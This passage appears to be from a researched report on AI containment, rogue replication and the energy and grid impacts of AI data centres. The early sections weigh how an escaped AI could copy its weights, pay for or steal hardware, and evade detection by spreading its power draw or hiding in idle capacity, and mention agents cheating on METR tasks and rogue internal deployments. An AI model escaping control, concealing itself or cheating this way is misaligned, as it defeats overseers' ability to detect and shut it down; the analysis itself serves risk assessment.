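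A checker could also err on the side of refusal. The proof's definition of containment requires the control procedure to allow every harmless program. Without this requirement, a safe checker is trivial to write, because it can refuse everything. A more useful one might search for a proof of safety for an hour and refuse any program for which it finds none. It would then refuse many harmless versions of HaltHarm. Some programming languages similarly reject a few correct programs to exclude a whole class of errors. Applied to an AI agent, such a checker would block any useful action that it could not prove safe. For an agent that browses the web and writes its own code, probably very few useful actions can be proved safe at present.

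Physical isolation doesn't require predicting what a program will do. A computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, could run HaltHarm harmlessly if no cable led to anything it could damage. The proof relies on the same idea when it assumes that T hurts nobody while running in isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would mean giving up the AI's benefits, which is a good objection but unrelated to computability. Their title therefore claims more than they prove, because the theorem rules out only a perfect filter, which an owner who accepts some lost usefulness doesn't need.

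### What an escaped system would need

If containment fails, the harm depends largely on how long the escaped system can keep running and whether it can spread. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described one such scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines rogue replication as the point at which one or a few agents can copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, so that a population of copies continues to run after its original task has ended. The organisation that first deployed the agents may believe it has shut them down.

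The idea grew out of earlier work on autonomous replication and adaptation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares METR's version with similar ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and finds that all three emphasize acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies treated replication as an ability that required safeguards. That paper is one of several that have tested whether AI systems can replicate themselves.

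Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who designed a set of such tests, divide replication into obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, installing them on other computers and staying there for long periods. The weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. A copy of the model cannot run without them, and they take up a lot of space. If they fill 5 terabytes, sending them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 11 hours. Limiting all outgoing data to 1 megabit per second would increase this to 15 months. Lampson's less demanding option of limiting the leak therefore works fairly well against the theft of large models, but it does not help with models whose developers have already published the weights.

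The copy also needs hardware with enough memory. Eight GPUs together hold a couple of terabytes at most, so a 5-terabyte model would need several servers with fast connections between them. Smaller models need much less memory, but they are usually less capable, which makes it harder for them to earn money and avoid detection.

An escaped system that rents its hardware has to pay for it. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, an essay written at a French AI safety centre, supposes that a GPU costs $1 an hour and asks whether an AI could continuously earn that much without help. If it could earn more, it could pay for more copies of itself, which would also earn money. At $1 an hour per GPU, a server with eight GPUs costs about $70,000 a year. Cryptocurrency might make payment easier. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that it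 is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is almost the same as acquiring resources.

An escaped AI might not be able to earn money honestly for long. If an AI can do a job for $1 an hour of computing, companies can run similar AIs to do it, and competition will push the price down towards $1 an hour. The escaped AI would have no customers who trusted it and probably worse hardware. It would make more by stealing, but its victims would then have a reason to look for it.

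*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers theft a realistic route and warns that a single capable agent without safeguards could be enough for people to lose control. It notes that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that an AI could use similar methods or hack humanoid robots to gain a physical foothold. The comparison omits that North Korea has a territory foreign police cannot enter, while an escaped AI's servers would be in other people's buildings. Hacked robots would still need electricity and spare parts, and people currently run nearly all the industries that supply them.

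An escaped system therefore depends on people not switching it off. In a reply to the French essay, one critic argues that rogue AIs would operate on the fringes of society, constantly fighting attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies despite having far less computing power. The critic accepts that a superintelligence could manage this, but thinks the threat from systems near human level is overrated. The critic worries more about AIs that use positions people gave them to subvert important institutions.

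The essay argues that the system needs to survive in only one place to spread again. A copy could lie dormant on a private computer, or somebody could download the model and restart it on purpose. The essay estimates a 60% chance that AIs able to adapt fully and resist shutdown would start an irreversible, gradual loss of control.

The critic's argument is stronger against a rogue AI's growth than against its survival. Old computer viruses persist for years because nobody cleans every machine, and a rogue AI might persist the same way. But a few surviving copies would not amount to a loss of control unless they became powerful enough to resist the people looking for them, which would generally require more hardware.

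### How much electricity it would use

NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack draws about 1.4 kW per chip, so a server with eight of these chips needs roughly 10 kW. Running 10,000 such servers, each with one large model, would take about 100 MW.

One server can handle many tasks at once, so there can be more agents than servers. The table below assumes 50 agents per server, purely for illustration, and uses the essay's price of $1 per GPU-hour. It leaves out cooling.

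| Servers | Agents at 50 per server | Power | Rent per year | Average American homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 kW | $70,000 | 8 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 2 MW | $14 million | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 100 MW | $700 million | 83,000 |

The need for hardware limits an escape. An AI system can copy its weights in hours, but running the copies takes chips and electrical transformers, which it cannot copy. Until it could have new data centres built, an escaped system would have to rent or steal existing computing capacity, paying for each additional server or deceiving its owner.

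The same requirements may also reveal the system. A new 100 MW load in one place needs a substation and conspicuous cooling equipment, and the utility would ask who would pay. If the system stole capacity from an existing data centre, the owner might notice that its own jobs ran more slowly or that chips were drawing power when they should have been idle. Network traffic between the system's copies, and payments for their servers, would provide further clues.

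However, a 100 MW load spread across the world would be hard to detect from electricity use alone. It is about 0.2% of the average draw of all data centres in 2025. A single server uses about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, so a utility has no reason to investigate it. An inattentive owner of a large data centre could also miss a modest amount of stolen computing that runs on idle capacity. A copy of the AI stored on a disk uses no electricity, but it does nothing until something starts it. Wide distribution also makes shutdown harder because, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out, there is no single plug to pull.

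An AI system might avoid most of these difficulties by staying where it is. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses rogue deployments, in which AI systems run inside an AI company without its permission. It suggests these could arise because companies train their models to solve problems aggressively by whatever means they find. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent that took extra computing time to solve a problem would already have chips, power and cooling, and the company would pay for them. On a campus that already draws a gigawatt, an extra few hundred kilowatts would be hard to distinguish from normal variation, so the company would have to find the extra work in its records of which jobs its chips were running.

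## Measurements of how much power AI uses

To spot stolen or wasted computing, the owner of a data centre must know how much energy ordinary work takes. Published figures for the energy use of a single chatbot answer have differed by a factor of about 100. Much of the difference comes from which equipment researchers include in the measurement, known as the measurement boundary.

### One chatbot request

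Google has published the best-documented figure for a commercial chatbot. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, slightly less energy than a television uses in nine seconds. The researchers measured power at the machines' power supplies and included idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, as well as cooling and conversion losses. They excluded training, outside networks and the user's device. When they counted only the active AI chips, as many earlier studies had done, they got 0.10 Wh.

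Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is a median, so half of Gemini text prompts used more. A small number of very long prompts could account for much of Gemini's total energy use without changing the median. The figure also becomes outdated quickly, since Google reports that the median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier.

Other estimates for short answers now agree fairly well. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) adjusted 134 published estimates so that each covered the server, cooling and power losses. After this adjustment, five independent estimates for the default model of a large chatbot service fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Only Google's was measured. Three come from models, and the fifth is the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave without explaining the method. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, puts the median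 at 0.31 Wh and finds that some prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed inefficient operation.

### Long reasoning and agents

A reasoning model writes a lot of extra text to work through a problem before it answers. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured the GPUs' energy use while 86 models with published weights answered seven sets of test questions. Across 44 pairs of runs that differed only in the reasoning setting, reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points.

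In longer runs, each of the last tokens took two to five times as much energy as each of the first. A long answer fills the chip's memory, so the chip can serve fewer requests at once while drawing nearly as much power. These measurements exclude the rest of the server and the cooling.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), whose measurements included the whole server, found that a competition mathematics problem took 87 Wh with reasoning and 50 Wh without, almost entirely because the model wrote 75% more tokens when reasoning. Both totals are very high for a single answer, probably because the chips were handling few requests at once, so the ratio is more informative than either total. For commercial services, Bahi gives a median of 4.7 Wh per reasoning answer and a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind that median come from one modelling study.

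AI agents use much more energy because they call the model again after every step. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of these tokens were text the agent had already processed and was rereading from a cache, a temporary store. He estimated that the agent used 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh.

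The token counts are exact, but Hausfather had to infer the energy. His result can be checked against energy rates from another analyst, Simon Couch, which *WFDB-x* (2026) also uses. Couch started from an estimate of the energy used by a typical chatbot query and assumed that the energy for each kind of token is proportional to Anthropic's price for it. The table applies Couch's rates to Hausfather's average prompt of 2.9 million tokens.

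| Kind of token | Tokens per prompt | Wh per million tokens | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read again from the cache | 2.78 million | 39 | 109 Wh |
| New input | 104,000 | 390 | 41 Wh |
| Output | 12,000 | 1,950 | 23 Wh |
| Total | 2.9 million | | about 170 Wh |

One such prompt uses as much energy as about 700 median Gemini prompts. The result depends heavily on the energy rate for cached text, which Couch puts at 10% of the rate for new input. At 1%, the total would be about 75 Wh, and at 25%, about 335 Wh.

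Hausfather is also a heavy user, with a median session of about 600 Wh compared with Couch's 41 Wh. The largest jobs use far more. *WFDB-x* describes a 15-day software project in which a main session and 166 sub-agents made 18,655 model calls. At Couch's rates, the main session alone would have used about 70 kWh, more than an average American household uses in two days.

Researchers have directly metered agents running on their own hardware. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports medians of 17 to 98 Wh per run, depending on the type of engineering task. This supports Hausfather's order of magnitude but can't confirm his figure, because the models and hardware were different.

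### Energy spent on failed or needless work

In eight of Yang and Armour's 44 pairs, the model scored lower with reasoning than without it. Many answers were cut short because the model reached the length limit while still reasoning. Requests reached the limit 17% of the time with reasoning and 3% without. A higher limit often improved the score, but the energy this took varied widely. In the last doubling of the limit, one model used 1 Wh for each additional point on a mathematics test, while another used 239 Wh.

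Reasoning is also sometimes unnecessary. A very small model tested in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models because it reasoned before every answer by default. Some reasoning is still worth the energy. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) found that two small models gave the most accuracy per unit of energy at a moderate limit of roughly 3,500 to 4,100 tokens. Above that range, energy use grew faster than accuracy.

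Agents can waste energy by continuing with a task they cannot finish. *AgentStop* (2026) ran a programming agent on a local model and measured about 3 Wh for each failed task. Every run that went past 60 steps failed, often after reaching the maximum number of steps. Stopping at step 60 would save less than half the energy, because the first ten steps used more than half of it. In the engineering tests, one agent worked for 187 minutes until it ran out of tokens, while another passed an easier task in 80 minutes. Energy use closely followed running time, so the longer run probably used more than twice as much.

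Adding more agents usually increases energy use. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared four set-ups on programming tasks. The simplest used the least energy in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the most complex never used the least.

An outsider can also cause such waste deliberately. Security researchers have shown that some specially written inputs make a model compute for much longer than ordinary requests do. An agent that reads web pages or emails could encounter such an input without its user noticing.

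A limit on tokens, steps or spending caps the loss in all these cases. None of them shows a system trying to acquire energy for its own purposes. The waste comes from poor judgement about when to stop, and it becomes a problem for the power supply only if millions of agents run on in this way.

### Training runs and the largest sites

A server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs draws 7.3 kW on average during training and 8.5 kW at most, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*. A training run on 100,000 of these GPUs would therefore average about 91 MW for the servers alone and use 66 GWh in 30 days, as much energy as 270 billion median Gemini prompts. The site would need a power supply of about 131 MW to cover peaks, cooling and a safety margin.

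According to Ostrovsky, the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 used about as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. This is an outside estimate, and it excludes the experiments before the final run.

The largest sites draw several times as much power as the example above. In September 2026, Epoch AI's ranking *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put xAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. Epoch AI's database gives 1,246 MW for the computing equipment. Both figures are estimates of capacity, not meter readings, and they change as companies add buildings and chips. In one hour at 946 MW, the site would use as much energy as nearly 4 billion median Gemini prompts.

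### What companies do not publish

In the sources Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI had published figures per query, and no company had published energy measurements for a leading closed agent or video generator. Mistral's figures were for emissions and water, and Google's study leaves out training. Anthropic gives no figure per prompt or per token, and Hausfather notes that it doesn't disclose where its data centres are or what powers them.

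Published estimates also leave out some of the energy used. Of the 132 energy values in Bahi's database, only seven cover all of the following: the chips, the rest of the server, idle machines and the building's overhead. Idle machines are a particular problem because companies keep them ready for busy periods, and outsiders can't tell how many there are.

These gaps matter most for agents. A company could measure the energy its agents use much as Google did for its chatbot, then publish the average and the spread along with the median. Without these figures, outsiders have to estimate energy use from prices, which also reflect profit, competition and the cost of chips.

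### National and global totals

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that all data centres consumed 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA reports that the total rose 17% to 485 TWh in 2025, while consumption at data centres built mainly for AI rose 50%. These totals are estimates because many data centres do not report their use. The consultancy Gartner, whose figures Bahi quotes, estimates 447 TWh for 2025, about 8% below the IEA's figure.

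AI's share of data-centre electricity is harder to determine because the same building may also store files, run websites and process payments. Gartner expects servers designed for AI to use 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026. That would be about 175 TWh, or an average of 20 GW. Ostrovsky estimates that AI uses a few percent of American electricity, well below air conditioning at 12% and lighting at 8%.

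Some writers think AI's energy use gets too much attention. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley argues that chatbots are not a serious climate problem today compared with driving, meat production or fossil-fuel power stations, although he accepts that AI harms some local environments. The measurements support him on chatbots, since a billion short answers a day, at 0.34 Wh each, use only 14 MW on average.

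Agents could change this. Bahi calculates that serving a billion people who each ask 20 short questions and give an agent ten tasks a day would take about 63 GW, almost as much as Gartner expects all data centres to draw in 2026. His figure is an illustration that assumes everyone uses agents as intensively as a few programmers do now. Efficiency gains could reduce it a lot, but so far they haven't reduced AI's total power use, because companies have used them to run larger models for more people.

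Data centres' share of the growth in electricity demand also varies widely from place to place. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main drivers of the 3% rise in world demand. Data centres added about 70 TWh, or roughly 8% of that rise. In the United States, however, they accounted for half of the growth, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Data centers drove half of U.S. power demand growth in 2025* (2026).

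According to the IEA, the United States used 45% of all data-centre electricity in 2024, followed by China with 25% and Europe with 15%. Within the United States, this demand is concentrated in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The US Energy Information Administration reports in *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) that annual electricity sales to the state's commercial customers grew by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025. It attributes the growth largely to data centres, along with electric vehicles and electric heating in buildings. Over roughly the same period, winter peak demand in the local utility's area rose by 45%, to 25,413 MW.

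The global share of 1.5% helps in judging the present effect on the climate, but it is of almost no use to grid operators in Virginia or in Ireland, where data centre capacity equals 18% of peak demand.

### Water, gas turbines and diesel

The median prompt to Google's AI used 0.26 millilitres of water for cooling, about five drops. Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, more than 170 times as much, but its life-cycle analysis covered much more than Google's measurement, so the two figures can't show which company's data centres use less water.

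At Google's rate of about 1.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW campus that used 7 TWh a year would consume roughly 21 million litres a day. Actual use could be much higher or lower, because data centres in cold regions can cool with outside air for much of the year, and some cooling systems recirculate their water while others evaporate it. Whether 21 million litres a day is a problem depends on the local water supply, especially in a dry summer.

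Ostrovsky reports that data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and that AI is responsible for only part of that. He estimates that about 65% of data centres' energy comes from nonrenewable sources, compared with 57% for the American grid. The share is higher partly because companies install gas turbines on site when a grid connection would take too long. xAI did this to get a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days.

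The turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers measured nitrogen dioxide in the air nearby and found that it rose after the turbines arrived. Such measurements are more relevant to residents' health than a company's estimate of its emissions. But the rise doesn't show exactly how much of the pollution came from the turbines, since traffic and other industry emit the same gas. It also doesn't show how many people became ill.

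The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, because turbines break down and the load varies. The spare turbines don't pollute while they are off, but the company may run several turbines at partial load, which is usually less efficient.

Most data centres also keep diesel generators for power cuts. Diesel exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides, and the generators often stand close together. The emission limits in their permits are a poor guide to normal pollution because the generators usually run only for tests and outages. A grid disturbance can start many of them at once, so neighbours may get most of a year's exhaust within a few hours.

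### Who pays

The best-studied effect on electricity prices is in the region served by PJM, a grid operator whose territory includes northern Virginia. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays the owners of power stations in advance to be available in a future year. Homes and businesses pay for this through their bills. If expected demand rises faster than companies can build power stations, the auction price rises and increases bills for all customers, including those who use no more electricity than before.

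Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that the $16.4 billion in charges for 2028/29 would have been $6.3 billion lower without data centres. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to data centres, or 46% of all charges.

Most of this money pays for demand that does not exist yet. Utility Dive reports that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of it for unfinished sites. If companies cancel some of those projects, customers will still have paid for power stations to stand ready for them.

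In the first half of 2026, data centres added $11.11 per MWh to PJM's wholesale electricity cost through the capacity market, bringing the total to $114.50 per MWh, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026). If suppliers passed on all of this increase, an average American household would pay about $10 more a month. These figures may understate the effect because they exclude any increase in energy and transmission costs that data centres caused.

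However, data centres explain only part of the recent rise in prices. The wholesale cost increased by $38.34 in a year, and energy accounted for $23.47 of that. Transmission bottlenecks and higher fuel costs caused most of the increase in energy prices. In a 2026 report for New Jersey's utility regulator, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues also point to obstacles outside the market that prevent companies from building power stations fast enough.

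A large new load doesn't have to raise prices. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that American states with faster growth in demand tended to have lower average retail prices. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use a large share of the power, prices often rose less than in the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025. A utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales. Once that capacity is used up, the utility has to build more, and the next data centre may raise costs for everyone. The state averages mostly describe the years before capacity ran short, while PJM's auctions reflect the shortage since then. A report by Virginia's legislature found that typical households there could eventually pay $37 more a month because of data centres.

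Regulators can change who pays by charging data centres for the lines and power stations they need. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centres out of the general auction and make them bring their own new generation. According to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026), Monitoring Analytics and state consumer advocates asked PJM in November 2026 to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the demand forecast. They warned that going ahead could needlessly cost customers billions of dollars and threaten the grid's reliability.

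## Recorded disturbances that data centres caused on power grids

Data centres can disturb a power grid within seconds. Between July 2024 and July 2026, data centres in Virginia dropped roughly 1,500 MW or more of demand on at least three occasions, each time after a fault on a transmission line and without any request from a grid operator.

### From a line fault to a load loss

When a short circuit on a transmission line makes the voltage dip, circuit breakers at both ends disconnect the line, usually within about a twentieth of a second. Many faults clear by themselves, for instance when a branch falls away from a wire, so the breakers reconnect the line. If the fault remains, the voltage dips again and the breakers disconnect the line again.

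In July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in Virginia. The breakers at the two ends tried to reconnect the line at different times, so nearby customers experienced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to 25–40% of normal, according to NERC's review of the incident.

Data centres with a battery UPS normally return to the grid after each voltage dip. A rotary UPS draws on a spinning flywheel while it starts a diesel engine, and it usually stays on diesel until someone switches it back by hand. Counters that track repeated dips also keep a site on backup power, and in 2024 they caused most of the lasting loss of load. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

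A sudden loss of demand raises the voltage as well as the frequency. Heavily loaded lines lose voltage along their length, so utilities connect devices called capacitor banks to raise it again. When the load disappears, the lines lose less voltage but the capacitors keep raising it. Data centres also protect their computers against high voltage, so the rise can cause more data centres to disconnect, which raises the voltage further. Operators can stop this by disconnecting capacitors or by connecting reactors, which lower the voltage.

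### Virginia, 22 July 2026

Part of a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia came loose at 7:56 on a Wednesday morning. Dominion, the local utility, found that a joint had overheated, apparently because somebody had not tightened its bolts properly. The breakers worked correctly during the first short circuit and each attempt to reconnect the line.

In PJM's account, data centres first cut their draw from the grid by 2,970 MW. The voltage rose, and their draw then fell by another 1,099 MW. Total load on PJM's system fell 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation by PJM's manager of reliability engineering (Wharton, 2026). PJM told power stations to reduce their output and brought supply and demand back within the permitted limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. The data centres returned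 to the grid within half an hour.

PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant impact on reliability. In *Large Load Risk*, an article from the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, Henry (2026) adds that the frequency spike appeared across the whole eastern grid and that conditions took longer than usual to return to normal. The effect was much greater locally, with Dominion's zone losing about 22% of its load.

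Dominion's and PJM's findings are preliminary, and their totals for the loss differ. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW. Load in Dominion's zone fell by 3,869 MW between two readings a minute apart, and load in PJM's whole system fell by 3,779 MW, which PJM rounds to 3,800. Neither organisation explained the differences in its presentation, but the figures probably measure slightly different things. The wave total includes all the load that disconnected, while the system readings also reflect any load that came back and any change in other customers' demand. If 200 MW had returned before the second wave, Dominion's two figures would agree. The times also conflict, because PJM recorded its lowest load almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave.

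Engineers also disagree about the cause. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames poor coordination. He argues that no individual setting was wrong, because switching to batteries does a data centre no harm, while a crashed rack is very expensive. But companies copied the same cautious designs across campuses, he says, so thousands of devices now react to the same dip in the same way. Nobody had matched the dip counters to the way utilities reconnect their lines.

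Savalia's explanation fits the 2024 event well and may fit the 2026 one. Dominion's log puts the first wave 24 seconds after the initial fault, when nearby sites had been through at least three dips, enough to trigger a typical counter. However, the conflicting times make this uncertain, and the preliminary findings do not identify which settings operated. If counters were the main cause, owners could prevent much of the problem by changing a setting, but equipment that cannot tolerate even one dip may need replacing.

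### How it compares with earlier events

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates a separate grid that serves most of the state. The Texas figures in the table come from *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (2025), by the ERCOT engineer Patrick Gravois, and from *Engaging with Large Loads*.

| Date | Place | Load lost | Peak frequency | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
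| December 2022 | West Texas | 1,560 MW, mostly not from data centres | 60.235 Hz | about 12 minutes |
| November 2023 to January 2025 | Texas, 24 events | 102–432 MW each | usually 60.02–60.04 Hz | within 2 minutes |
| July 2024 | Virginia | about 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | about 4 minutes |
| February 2025 | Virginia | about 1,500 MW (PJM) | not given | not given |
| July 2026 | Virginia | about 3,800 MW | 60.092 Hz | 9 minutes, to regain balance |

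The loss in July 2026 was about two and a half times as large as the one in July 2024, and the frequency rose roughly twice as far above 60 Hz. The February 2025 figure is less certain. Utility Dive reports that NERC put a loss that month, probably the same event, at 1,800 MW and recorded another of 428 MW. NERC counted two losses above 1,000 MW at data centres in 2025 and many more above 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association.

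In May 2026, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, claimed that better communication had greatly reduced such events in Virginia or, in some cases, eliminated them (quoted in Marshall, 2026, *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*). The largest loss on PJM's record came 11 weeks later, so better communication had not solved the problem, though it may have prevented some smaller events.

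All 24 of the smaller Texas events involved cryptocurrency mines. NERC (2026) reviewed how these mines behaved separately, and Wharton (2026) summarizes the results in *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews*. By then ERCOT had counted 26 events, in which the affected mines cut their demand by 17% to 95%. Most mines have no UPS or backup generators, so their machines stop when the voltage falls to around 70% of normal. The grid loses their demand, just as it does when a data centre switches to backup power and keeps computing.

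ERCOT's site-by-site records show that the load lost in a voltage dip depends heavily on the owner's equipment. On 17 June 2024, the voltage at two neighbouring mines dipped to 84% of normal. One mine lost its entire load, while the other lost 23%. The loss also depends on the type of fault. Transmission lines carry electricity on three conductors, called phases. In central Texas, faults on one phase cut the affected mines' demand by 17–40%, while faults involving all three cut it by about two-thirds.

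Other industries can disconnect in the same way. The West Texas event of December 2022 began with a fault that lasted about a third of a second because a breaker failed. Hundreds of customers lost load, including oil and gas sites, and Gravois attributes only about 162 MW of the 1,560 MW lost to large electronic loads. Some power stations also disconnected, removing 112 MW of generation. The loss of load was less than half that of July 2026, but the frequency rose more than twice as far above normal, mainly because the Texas grid is much smaller than the eastern one. ERCOT acknowledges in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) that three of its more recent large-load events involved neither data centres nor cryptocurrency mines. In one, the utility's own protection had disconnected many of the oil and gas sites.

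### Power swings from training runs

A data centre's computers can also disturb the grid without a line fault. When thousands of chips in a training run pause to exchange results and then restart together, demand can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second, according to Bashir and colleagues.

The frequency of these power swings matters as well as their size. On a large grid, groups of distant generators can swing against each other, typically between once every ten seconds and once a second. A load that rises and falls at the same rate adds to this movement with each change. Mughees and colleagues explain that some of the slower cycles in training fall within this range. The pauses for communication between chips can repeat 20 to 40 times a second, a rate at which they could disturb the converters that connect modern equipment to the grid. Marshall reports that in 2025 dozens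 of scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned that AI power swings could physically damage grid infrastructure.

The best-documented oscillation at a data centre occurred in Dominion's area, where instruments repeatedly recorded a data-centre load oscillating about 14.7 times a second in 2022 and 2023. Mughees and colleagues describe one episode that lasted nearly two hours overnight and caused visible flicker near three substations. It started soon after four nearby hydroelectric generators had reduced their output, which weakened the local grid. Dominion's investigators traced the oscillation to a single campus. Its frequency matched the speed at which a UPS or similar converter adjusts its voltage, so the most likely cause is that the campus's power electronics kept overcorrecting as they interacted with the weakened grid. AI training probably played no part, since the same thing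 could have happened at a campus running ordinary web servers.

NERC cited "significant oscillations" among the reasons for its May 2026 alert, but no public incident review appears to have traced an oscillation to a particular training run. Bashir and colleagues present the July 2024 load loss as a grid-scale example of the rapid ramps that training causes. This contradicts NERC's review, which found that backup-power controls had removed the load in response to the line fault.

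### What simulations add

With so few records, researchers have to rely on simulations. In *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads*, Kwon, Mukherjee and Adetola (2025) used a modified version of a standard test grid with 68 connection points, 16 generators and 35 loads. They placed three data centres near each other that together used 35–37% of all the electricity on the grid. For two of the three load patterns, they scaled up power measurements from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they generated the third from simulated computing jobs.

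Sharp spikes in demand caused large and erratic changes in frequency. When one data centre's load kept oscillating, the frequency fluctuated persistently, but the grid did not go down. When the researchers made these swings 1.6 times as large, the frequency collapsed after 12 seconds. A gradual, stepwise increase in load caused only regular oscillations, and the grid's controls kept up with it.

They also tested damping, which is how quickly the grid's oscillations die away. As the three data centres' load grew, the damping ratio of one slow oscillation fell from about 1.15% to below 0.5%. Each swing had been about 7% smaller than the one before it, but became only about 3% smaller. At 15% above the normal data-centre load, the model became unstable. Moving the data centres elsewhere on the grid greatly improved the damping of some oscillations but made others unstable.

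The simulation shows that power swings like those from AI training could make a grid collapse, but it is poor evidence that any real grid is close to collapsing. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. Even in Dominion's zone, they account for only about 27% of an earlier record peak, and the zone can draw on the much larger eastern grid. Scaling up measurements from one cluster also assumes that several huge sites would fluctuate as sharply as a small one, and that unrelated jobs would not smooth out each other's swings.

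Mughees and colleagues had a more reassuring result for a different type of oscillation. They simulated a 1 GW data centre connected to grids of varying strength, gave each grid a small disturbance and measured how the voltage settled. On the strongest grid, each swing was about 77% smaller than the last, compared with about 61% on a grid a third as strong. Every case that stayed within the equipment's operating limits was stable. But the simulations tested recovery from a single small disturbance, and a training run may keep disturbing the grid for weeks.

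### Shortage in the heat of July 2026

A grid can also run short of power while all its equipment works normally. Operators in North America declare energy emergencies at three levels. They declare the first when they expect to need all available generation, the second when they call on customers to reduce demand, and the third when they cut customers off or prepare to do so.

PJM (2026) issued first-level alerts for five days in July. On 2 and 3 July it moved to the second level and ordered reductions in electricity use from customers who had agreed to them in advance. On the evening of 2 July, it also instructed power stations around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's zone to run at full output. On both evenings it warned that it might direct large loads, such as data centres, to switch to their backup generators. It had already requested a federal emergency order to permit this.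 Its log of emergency actions to 28 July contains no order to cut off ordinary customers.

The log lists PJM's actions but not how much each cause contributed to the shortage. On 3 July, load in Dominion's zone reached 25,192 MW, the highest so far that summer. Data centres accounted for thousands of megawatts of that load, and air conditioning probably did too. Without the data centres, however, utilities would also have built fewer power stations and lines.

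Backup generators could have relieved this shortage. The switch to backup power three weeks later caused a disturbance because it was unplanned. When a switch is planned, operators can reduce generation elsewhere as fast as demand on the grid falls.

### Blackouts and the risk of larger events

No public incident review appears to have traced a blackout to AI or to data centres generally. Marshall reports that the July 2024 loss caused no outage. Perhaps the nearest case is in a NERC review of spring and autumn shortages, which Wharton summarizes. In one area where demand had grown rapidly, operators cut off customers three times. The summary lists power stations and lines out of service, poor forecasts, and falling wind and solar output as contributing factors. It does not identify the new demand, which may have included data centres.

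The reviews also can't show how much of any loss came from AI, because much of data centres' work is unrelated to AI and a utility's meter records how much power they draw, not what it is used for. The protective equipment responds the same way whatever work the computers are doing, so AI adds to this risk mainly by making data centres larger and more numerous.

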